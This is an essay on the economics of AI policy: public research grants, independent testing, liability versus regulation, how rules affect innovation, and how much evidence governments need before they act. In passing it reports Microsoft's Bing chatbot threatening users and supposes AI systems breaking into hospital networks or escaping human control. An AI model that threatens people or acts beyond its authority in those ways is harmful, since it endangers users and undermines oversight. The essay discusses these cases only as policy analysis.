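Some evidence suggests that this would be a real loss. Howell and four co-authors followed people who worked on grants at 22 universities. When federal funding fell, these workers' chance of founding a high-tech start-up dropped by nearly half, while their chance of appearing as an inventor on a patent doubled. They also published less, with a larger drop for basic and highly cited work, so less of the research reached other people. The NBER overview attributes this partly to companies that replaced the lost money and wanted to own the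 results.

Some uses of AI in science also offer little profit to anyone. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists the automatic rechecking of published studies, research on treatments that no one can patent, and basic brain science. Firms would have little reason to fund this work, so most of what a grant pays for would not happen otherwise. However, the essay also describes obstacles that money alone won't remove. Many government datasets are stored in computer systems too old to be used for AI training, and the scientists who lead research projects spend almost half their time on grant paperwork.

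The $5 billion will come out of the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies while total federal research funding declines in 2027. If an agency pays for an AI project by canceling a chemistry project, society gains only the difference in value between the two. This is crowding out within the government's own budget, and the difference could be negative, given the returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found for ordinary nondefense research.

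How an agency words its call for proposals may matter as much as the amount it awards. The US Air Force ran two kinds of grant competition side by side, one with narrowly specified topics and one in which firms could propose anything they thought it would need. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to raise venture capital, to patent and to have its technology adopted by the military, whereas winning one with specified topics had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes. An agency that funds AI for science could likewise let scientists choose the problem.

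### Building the defense first

Grants can also change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for research funders and governments in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). A government can fund safety features for a risky technology, defenses against it, or a less risky substitute that does the same job.

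Suppose AI will be able to find and exploit flaws in hospital software three years from now, but a tool that repairs those flaws automatically won't be ready for five. Hospitals would be exposed for two years. A grant that made the repair tool ready two years sooner would remove that exposure without slowing anything down, and the government wouldn't need to know whether AI as a whole does more good than harm.

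Fist and colleagues argue that AI is particularly open to this kind of steering. AI progresses quickly where training data is plentiful, so paying for the right dataset could help developers build a defensive capability before an offensive one. One proposal in the collection their essay introduces would have the Defense Department organize attackers and defenders to test AI models for hidden, dangerous behavior. Another would build checks into AI chips so that outsiders could verify how people use the chips without seeing private data. As a precedent, they cite Operation Warp Speed, the US program that helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months.

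They agree with critics that some safety proposals are brittle, such as licensing every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. But they think companies may have too little reason to prevent misuse, since the public would bear most of the harm. They estimate that technical research on AI misuse and loss of control makes up about 2 percent of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. The $725 billion in spending planned for 2026 is about 7,000 times that older estimate. Britain's AI Security Institute added to the research funding in July 2025 by launching the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control, backed by governments, companies and charities.

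Safety research can also make AI more capable. A method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer, but also more useful and easier to sell, and the profits pay for a more powerful model. A study of how models find software flaws could help an attacker. In the hospital example, if a grant brings both the repair tool and the attack forward by two years, hospitals are exposed for just as long, starting two years earlier.

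This objection rules out some safety grants but not all. The work most likely to raise capability is often work that companies want for their own products and would probably fund anyway. Grants for it therefore often add little and risk speeding up the wrong thing. A funder can reduce both problems by choosing research that protects outsiders and does little for the product, such as better monitoring for new diseases or an independent test for a dangerous ability that a company would prefer not to find. Funders will sometimes guess wrong. Fist and colleagues concede that no one knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in computing and biology.

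### What a smaller risk of catastrophe is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) estimates how much the United States could reasonably pay to avoid the worst outcomes. (This is a different Jones from Summers's co-author.) American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones calculates that if the risk is spread over two decades, the country could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

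He checks this against Covid, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP because of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He notes that many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. In most of the scenarios he considers, his formal model also justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

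The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely. Spending 1 percent of GDP for twenty years costs about a fifth of one year's GDP, so, ignoring discounting, it is worthwhile only if it lowers a 1 percent risk by nearly a fifth. No one has measured how much risk a dollar of AI safety research removes.

The 1 percent is also disputed, but the case for spending more than $100 million a year doesn't depend on it. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, at 0.01 percent, removing it would still be worth $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $17 billion a year over two decades. Another $100 million a year would pay for itself if it removed about 0.6 percent of that smaller risk. This seems achievable, though it is a guess. Spending billions more would be harder to defend at first, because there are few trained researchers and some of the money would only raise their salaries,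 as Jaffe and colleagues warned about research in general.

Jones's percentages are not a recommended research budget either. The Covid figure measures lost economic activity, and a country could give up 1 percent of GDP to reduce AI risk by accepting slower progress. His argument supports giving up a lot of economic output for safety, but it does not show that grants are the best way to do so.

### The American testing center

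The case for public funding is especially strong for independent testing. Governments lack a measure of danger that would let them tell project B from project A, and testing can supply part of it. A reliable result also greatly benefits people other than the buyer, including rivals, insurers and the public, so private buyers will fund too little testing.

In the United States, this work falls to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, and the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Its budget is direct government spending but serves the same purpose as a research grant. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff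 at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a British budget of about $80 million, even though Britain has far fewer frontier AI companies to test. By Jones's valuation of a life, the American center would cover its cost if it prevented one death a year.

The center may get more money. In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. An authorization only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

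A larger budget would not solve the center's other problems. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since then. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the administration will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

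The halt in publication weakens the case for public funding most directly. A secret test may still help the company that built the model and the officials who read the result. But customers cannot use it to choose a safer product, and other researchers cannot check it or build on it.

Publishing the results again would not oblige anyone to act on them. The AP compares AI with cars, for which the federal road safety agency runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. AI companies agreed under Biden to share details of their models voluntarily, and their September 2026 accord with Trump is also voluntary. The Trump administration has not said how it will monitor what the companies do. Some bills in Congress would give the center more authority.

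Without a rule, research may not be enough to get a safeguard installed. A grant might pay for inventing the safeguard for project B, and a public laboratory might prove that it works, but the firm would still leave it out because it costs the firm 4. It would leave it out even if a second grant lowered the cost to 1. The firm would install the safeguard voluntarily only if customers would pay extra for it or further research made it free. Research on defenses that other people can use avoids this problem, because a hospital can repair its software whether or not the AI company cooperates.

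## What regulation prevents and what it costs

A rule requiring project B's firm to install its safeguard would raise the project's value to society from −4 to 7. A ban would prevent all of the harm, but society would also forgo the 7. To choose the better rule, officials have to know that the safeguard exists and works.

### From disclosure to bans

Rules for a new technology range from mild to severe, and the severe ones usually require officials to know more.

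| Rule | What the company has to do | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish facts about its product, such as test results | Which facts matter, and who could use them |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities about accidents and near misses | What counts as an incident |
| Audit | Let outsiders check its work | Roughly what good practice looks like |
| Safety standard | Build or run the product in a set way | Which safeguards work, and what they cost |
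| Licence | Get approval before building or selling | How to tell a safe product from a dangerous one in advance |
| Moratorium | Stop for a time | What would have to change before work could resume |
| Ban | Stop for good | That no version of the product would be worth its harm |

An official who knows very little about a new AI model can still require its developer to publish test results or report any break-in by the model. This information can help officials write stricter rules later. A safety standard is harder to get right. If officials require a safeguard that doesn't work, project B's firm pays 4, the harm stays at 20, and the project's value falls from −4 to −8. Licensing depends on having a test that project A passes and project B fails. If the test is no better than a coin toss, licensing stops useful work as often as dangerous work.

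A ban is easy to write, and an inspector only has to find out whether anyone is doing what it forbids. It is hard to justify, though, because the legislature has to be confident that no future safeguard will make the activity worthwhile. A moratorium requires less confidence, but one with no condition for ending can become a permanent ban that nobody voted for.

The order in the table is approximate. A standard that no firm can meet amounts to a ban, and a licence that takes a week may burden a firm less than an audit that takes six months.

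Officials must also decide what a rule covers. Many proposals for frontier AI apply to any model above a technical threshold, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that companies update their models almost weekly and that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at a later stage. He would regulate the company instead, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

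### Safety rules or lawsuits

In 1984, Shavell listed four factors that help determine whether a government should rely on safety rules or on liability. If an AI model helped someone release an engineered virus that killed a million people, the harm would come to $10 trillion, at the value of $10 million per life that American policymakers use.

Liability works best when the firm knows more about the risk than officials do, because the firm can then choose the cheapest precautions itself. An AI company knows how it trained its model and how the model performed in tests, while officials know only what the company tells them and what they learn from their own tests. But the company's advantage may be smaller than this suggests because, as Ball points out, researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. A government with secret intelligence about biological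 weapons may also know more than the company about what an attacker still lacks.

The firm also has to be able to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth five times its cost to society.

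Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and the usual remedy is compulsory insurance. If the law made Shavell's restaurant owner insure against the full $100,000 of harm from a fire, a fair premium would be $4,000 a year without sprinklers and $1,000 with them, so he would spend the $2,000 on sprinklers after all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines the idea for frontier AI, reports strong evidence from environmental law that firms behave differently when they cannot pay, and that compulsory insurance can help. But an insurer must be able to estimate the risk and pay the claim. No insurer has a record of AI catastrophes from which to set a premium, and an insurer could not pay a $10 trillion claim any more than the company could. Compulsory insurance could still work for smaller accidents, such as a model shutting down a hospital's computers.

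Liability also fails if nobody sues. If criminals used a model to steal $100 from each of a million people, and a lawsuit cost each victim $200, none of them would sue alone, so liability would give the developer no reason to spend even $1 per victim on prevention. Survivors of an engineered epidemic would have enough reason to sue, but they might not be able to prove which model the attacker used, or that he needed it. Suing is easier when an AI system breaks into a company's network, because the company has lawyers and computer logs.

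Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation because courts, unlike Shavell's restaurant inspectors, act only after an accident. But lawsuits are expensive too, and several American estimates put the cost of running the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Frontier AI, unlike the restaurant business, also has only a few developers to inspect. Inspecting five of them at $20 million each would cost $100 million a year, a thousandth of the $100 billion in expected harm. Inspecting every small business that builds a product on their models would cost far more and prevent much less harm.

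For the catastrophe, then, only the first factor favors liability, and not by much. This fits Shavell's conclusion that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion article, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), explains why he recommends using both. Regulators don't know enough to set the perfect standard, and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to produce perfect care, but regulation and liability can each partly make up for the other's weakness.

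Legal scholars disagree about whether AI policy should focus more on rules set in advance or on liability after harm occurs. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarizes Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski's case for advance rules, which let society decide together how developers should design AI and prevent injuries that a court could only compensate. Scherer adds that AI may be hard to control once it exists, but that this does not make its development any harder to regulate. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues for more attention to liability. AI systems change with new data and behave differently in different settings, so even a sophisticated list of risks will miss harms that appear only in use, and someone has to decide who is responsible for those harms and what the victims should get. This is a good reason to have liability law ready, though it does little to justify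 relying on it for accidents that no company could pay for.

### Why Gans prefers liability

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, seems to contradict Shavell. He compares four policies for a technology that might be harmful and ranks liability first, then a tax, then a ban on using the technology, and finally a ban on researching it.

In his model, researchers can improve either of two rival technologies over two periods, and people can find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it. Suppose that each successful round of research makes a technology worth 10 more to its users, and that the first technology turns out to do harm of 15. It is worth 10 − 15 = −5 to society after one successful round, and would be worth 20 − 15 = 5 after a second.

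A ban on using the technology avoids the loss of 5 but also prevents the later gain, because no one will work on the second version if no one may use it. A ban on research is even worse, because people keep using the harmful first version and no one may improve it. A tax of 15 makes people give up the first version, but researchers can still profit from the second, which leaves its users 5 ahead after tax.

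In Gans's model, liability works better than the tax because it also covers the rival technology. Gans assumes that politicians will tax only a technology already known to be harmful. A rival whose harm is still uncertain goes untaxed, so too many people switch to it. Under liability, the rival's users also have to consider that they may end up paying for harm. A tax on the expected harm of both technologies could do as well as any policy in the model, but the government would have to tax products that had not yet hurt anyone.

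One of the odder results is that a government may want more research on the harmful technology, and that in some cases the best tax on it is zero. If the rival technology may be just as bad, the safest course can be to improve the harmful one until its benefits outweigh its damage.

All of this depends on the size of the harm. Gans assumes that the harm exceeds the technology's value after one round of research but not after two. If the harm in the example were 25 instead of 15, even the improved version would be worth −5, and a ban would prevent no later gain. Gans says that a harm this large strengthens the case for prohibition. He also assumes that nobody pays more than the value they got from the technology, and that everyone can abandon a harmful technology after the first period without lasting damage. An accident that kills a million people fits neither assumption well.

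Gans and Shavell therefore disagree less than they seem to. Liability works for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because the damage is limited, the victim knows about it and the company can pay. For an engineered epidemic, restriction is the better choice under Gans's own conditions. Gans also admits that his liability regime is optimistic in practice, and that this is one reason bans are easier to impose.

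### What earlier rules did to innovation

We can use theory to rank the policies, but we have to measure how large their effects are. Most of the good studies are about rules that have little to do with AI.

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and take on other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen use this threshold to study how regulation affects innovation. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Because that drop could have other causes, they also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a firm's exports rose for reasons outside its control. Firms normally innovate more when their market grows, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because they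 did not want to grow past the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues then used a model to estimate the cost to the whole economy. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation by about 5.7 percent, which lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. They estimated a loss of at least 2.2 percent of consumption. Because the model treats the rules as a pure tax, these figures leave out whatever workers gain from a safety committee.

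The rules discouraged only small improvements. Firms patented just as many radical inventions, probably because a firm that will cross the regulatory threshold anyway wants to end up well past it. Not every labor rule discourages innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite research that found more innovation in American states after they made it harder to dismiss workers.

A threshold for AI could have a similar effect. If a law covers models that cost more than $100 million to train, some developers will stop at $99 million. This could be good or bad, depending on whether the extra $1 million would have made the model more dangerous or more useful.

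The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a closer comparison for AI regulation because it applies to software. It took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent.

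The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of attempts also prevents many successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduces the value that users get from apps by 32 percent.

The apps did become less intrusive, although they had been moving that way before the law. The study does not put a value on the extra privacy, so the 32 percent figure leaves out that benefit. The figure also comes from a model of the market. Because the law covers any firm in the world that handles Europeans' data, the before-and-after comparison had few unaffected apps to compare with, and other changes in the app market could account for part of the drop. A survey of 650 German developers suggests that the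 law caused at least some of it. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

Liability can also discourage innovation, sometimes in firms that are not being sued. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied American medical implants after the companies that supplied their plastics suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. They compared changes in implant innovation with changes in technologies that the lawsuits did not affect. Innovation in implants, measured by patents, fell by 35 percent, according to Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. A supplier that earns little from implants can avoid the risk by refusing to sell to implant makers,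 which leaves them without the materials they need. An AI developer that had to pay for every mistake its model made in a hospital might likewise stop serving hospitals.

In a later study of medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) found that lawsuits made companies, including those that had not been sued, less likely to launch new products of the kind in dispute. However, the companies kept patenting at the same rate, and their devices appear to have become safer, as supporters of such lawsuits hope.

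### Rules that prompted inventions

Some rules have created a market for inventions that nobody would otherwise have bought. The American chemist Thomas Midgley developed leaded gasoline and the refrigerant gases that thinned the ozone layer, two of the 20th century's most harmful products. Governments forced a switch from both to substitutes that cost more at the time. Gans notes that regulation stimulated both the adoption of the substitutes and the research that improved them.

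In 1970, for example, the US Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent within roughly five years, before they had a technology ready that could do it. The deadlines slipped, but from the 1975 model year most new cars had a catalytic converter, which turns the worst exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins a converter, so these cars needed unleaded gasoline. Between 1976 and 1980, as the amount of lead in gasoline fell, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

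Congress could set a limit on car exhaust without knowing how to build a catalytic converter, and an inspector could check compliance with an instrument. No instrument can measure how dangerous an AI model is. The closest equivalents are tests for particular abilities, such as helping to design a virus.

### What AI rules cost

The most demanding parts of the EU's AI Act, which apply to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, have not taken effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Any figure for their cost is therefore a forecast, often from someone with a stake in the answer. Companies that predict ruinous costs are usually arguing against a bill. The European Commission was promoting its own bill in 2021 when it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for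 a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus several thousand euros for verification.

The total cost also depends on how many systems the law covers. The EU had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk. Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, cite a study that found 18 percent were clearly high-risk and another 40 percent possibly so. If all 58 percent were high-risk, the total cost would be almost four times as high as under the EU's upper estimate. But the study predates the final text of the law, and companies whose systems might count as high-risk may redesign them to avoid the category.

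State laws on frontier AI cover far fewer companies, and those companies can easily afford the paperwork. If a law led each of the four companies that together plan $725 billion of capital spending to hire 100 specialists at $500,000 a year, they would spend $200 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of that total. Delay would matter much more, because a licence that took three months to obtain would postpone $3 billion in sales of a model expected to earn $1 billion a month, along with any benefit to its users. So disclosure and reporting rules should cost frontier developers little, while the cost of a licence depends mainly on how fast and reliable the test is.

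### Capture, concentration and weak enforcement

Regulated companies may come to control the regulator, which economists call capture. They have more money and expertise than the agency, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Ball considers a single central regulator a poor choice for frontier AI, both for practical reasons and because of the politics it would create. He proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Developers might choose the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against that.

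Regulatory capture is a serious objection to licences, because a captured agency can refuse them to new competitors. The objection is weaker against a duty to publish test results, because rivals, journalists and academics can read the results themselves. Even without a regulator, companies could still lobby for grants, contracts and immunity from lawsuits.

Regulation can also concentrate a market, because much of its cost is the same for large and small firms. A $10 million compliance program costs a firm with $50 million in sales 20 percent of its revenue, but costs one with $50 billion only 0.02 percent. After the GDPR, the average new app had more users than before, as Janßen and colleagues would expect if developers needed a larger audience to cover higher costs.

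Frontier AI is already concentrated because training is expensive, and a law can exempt small firms. But an exemption needs a threshold, which discourages firms from growing past it, as in France. Thresholds also go out of date. Ball warns that a threshold that covers only today's leaders will later cover smaller firms, which may not be able to comply. Legislators can reduce this problem by raising the threshold regularly, though that risks exempting older models that are still dangerous.

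When a government does not enforce a rule, firms that ignore it gain an advantage over firms that pay to comply. By April 2022, almost four years after the GDPR took effect, European authorities had imposed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion. The average fine was about €1.5 million, a small expense for a large company, though WhatsApp alone was fined €225 million. Some firms could also evade a national rule by moving abroad, and others could lose ground to Chinese rivals that do not have to follow it.

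But even if the GDPR was weakly enforced, it led thousands of developers to withdraw apps or change how they handled data, and most of them were never fined. Frontier developers are also easier to watch than millions of app makers. The greater difficulty is that an inspector may not recognize a violation, because a company can follow every written procedure and still release a dangerous model.

### Harms that never happened

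Researchers can count the apps that left a store or the patents that firms did not file, but not the accidents that a rule prevented. Suppose that a law lowers the risk of the $10 trillion accident over the next decade from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The law would be worth $50 billion, but the decade would very probably pass without the accident whether or not the law existed. An economist looking back would then find delayed products and compliance bills, but no benefit.

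This makes rules against rare disasters look worse in the data than they are. It doesn't mean that any particular rule works, because ten years without a catastrophe would probably follow a useless law too, and its supporters could claim the credit. Some losses from regulation are just as invisible. Nobody knows what the apps that developers never built would have done, so Janßen and colleagues needed a model to estimate their value.

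The effect of a rule is easier to measure when the harm is common. Lead poisoned millions of people a little, so blood tests could show within a few years that cutting lead in gasoline was reducing exposure. For AI, the closest substitutes are measures of frequent events, such as the number of attempted break-ins by AI systems, or the share of dangerous requests that a model fulfills in tests before and after a developer adds a safeguard. A fall in those numbers would be evidence that a rule was working, but it would not measure how much the risk of a catastrophe had fallen.

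## How much evidence should a government have before it acts?

Researchers struggle to measure what a rule has prevented even years later, but a legislature has to decide before there is anything to measure. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

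Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908, governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded gasoline. By the time the problems were obvious, refineries, roads and suburbs had grown up around the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

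The dilemma is different from the pacing problem, the claim that law moves more slowly than technology. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) separates the two, and blames the pacing problem partly on people who quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and partly on governments too dysfunctional to adapt. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still wouldn't have known what the law should say. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that regulation tends to lag behind innovation even when the risks are well understood, as it did with car exhaust.

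### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict a new technology's effects. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that a government following this advice should keep several technologies available, prefer options with low fixed costs, and choose many small units over a few huge ones. Collingridge's examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power and the space shuttle, which took years to build and needed specialized infrastructure.

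Some decisions about frontier AI are easier to reverse than others. A data center costs billions of dollars, but a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot recall the copies.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some ability to predict. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. A less flexible route may also be better when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy therefore recommends that developers include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, but he doesn't insist that every technology be easy to correct. He adds that for most technologies, what people know is somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that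 arrives too late.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* supports him on that point. It finds that industrial democracies have controlled many of the risks of new technology, often because the harm came about in a familiar way. Even when a factory uses an untried process, for example, chemists may already know what its smoke will do. The hard cases include technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities. AI as a whole is one of these, but some of its dangers are familiar. An AI system that breaks into a hospital's network exploits the same kinds of flaws as a human intruder, so officials can prepare for it without knowing everything else that AI will do.

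### Precaution and permission

When officials don't know whether a technology is dangerous, they can follow a default rule, the best known of which is the precautionary principle. Under its weak version, which appears in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version bars anyone from introducing a technology until they have shown that it is safe.

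The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite default, permissionless innovation, in his book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems as they arise.

Nuclear power is a good test of the strong precautionary principle because both accepting and rejecting it carried grave risks. A government that applied the principle would have banned reactors, since nobody could prove that a meltdown would never happen. But the main alternative was coal. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards and is projected to cause 4,000 deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Applying the principle to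 coal as well would forbid both ways of making electricity, while applying it only to the newer technology would protect coal just because it came first.

The weak principle rules out one bad argument for doing nothing, but officials can't use it alone to decide what to do. It calls for cost-effective measures, and officials lack the estimates they need to identify them.

Thierer's default also gives no clear answer, because it sets no threshold for how likely a disaster must be before the case against a technology becomes compelling. Everyone agreed that a reactor could do serious harm, but they disagreed about how likely that was. Governments permitted reactors, with precautions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the industry's good safety record partly to multiple layers of backup equipment and to the small number of competent organizations that officials had to watch.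 The record therefore does not show that reactors would have been safe without those precautions.

Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model raises the same difficulty. If the model could help someone make a virus, dealing with the problem later may be impossible. But if a government bans publication, a few companies may gain enormous power. A developer following the strong precautionary principle could not publish the weights, and a government following it could not ban their publication.

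### Suffocation and exploding boilers

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give an example of misplaced precaution in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). They write that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried mainly that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

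This supports the case for waiting. A speed limit of 20 miles an hour would have removed much of the benefit of railways without making boilers any stronger, and it might have made officials feel they had dealt with the danger.

But the example also helps people who want to act, because boilers exploded while the authorities worried about something else. The danger was foreseeable, since one of the engineer Richard Trevithick's steam engines had blown up at Greenwich in 1803, killing four men, more than 25 years before the first intercity railway opened. A rule requiring owners to report every fatal accident, whatever the cause, would have drawn attention to boilers without anyone having to guess that they were the problem.

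Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that a government can amend a rule as it learns more, so it does not have to choose between acting now on the wrong problem and waiting until it is too late. They admit that rules tend to stay as they are, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or harmful policies, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to the danger.

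Many people in American politics have asked for more evidence. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and said that policy had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful because there is no past data to check them against.

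In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that if governments demand strong evidence before making any rule, they may never get it, because companies control much of what outsiders can learn. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid investigating too openly. If an engineer describes a possible defect in an email, an injured customer's lawyer can later show the email to a jury, and lawyers commonly warn companies about this. A law that requires every developer to document risks would stop companies from protecting themselves by writing nothing down.

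Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased toward what is easy to measure, and even those measurements can mislead. They cite a study of AI safety tests which found that many mostly measured a model's general capabilities. A long run of success can also make people wrongly believe a technology is safe. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

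They also compare the calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades insisting that the science was unsettled. One prominent call for evidence-based AI policy was written by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, and five of the 17 had business ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not make the request wrong. The US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer when a doctor told Congress in 1965 that it was too early to act on tobacco. The tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, whereas there is no comparable evidence that AI will kill large numbers of people.

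The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues that people can foresee a disaster that has no recent precedent. Geologists were fairly confident that Mount St. Helens was about to erupt, although it had been quiet for more than a century. But geologists understood how volcanoes work and could study the mountain's earlier eruptions. The comparison suits an AI-assisted cyberattack better than it suits losing control of a machine smarter than people.

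Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence.

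They list 15 policies of this kind, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had adopted nine fully and five partly as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and they too wanted incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues want the law to require both, whereas Bommasani's group did not specify what role regulators should play in them.

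Mittelsteadt (2024) argues in *Shaping the AI Revolution* that society discovers a technology's dangers by using it widely, and that no laboratory can certify a model as free of risk before release. He is probably right about ordinary harms, but officials may not hear about the dangers that users discover. A reporting duty would help, and Mittelsteadt himself wants Congress to authorize a government institute to survey AI threats. Learning from widespread use would do too much harm if the danger were an engineered epidemic.

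### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, who proposes private certification in place of a central AI regulator, opposes early regulation even though he thinks superintelligence is likely. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that there was an 80 to 90 percent chance of it within 20 years. He had recently left the White House, where he was the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan.

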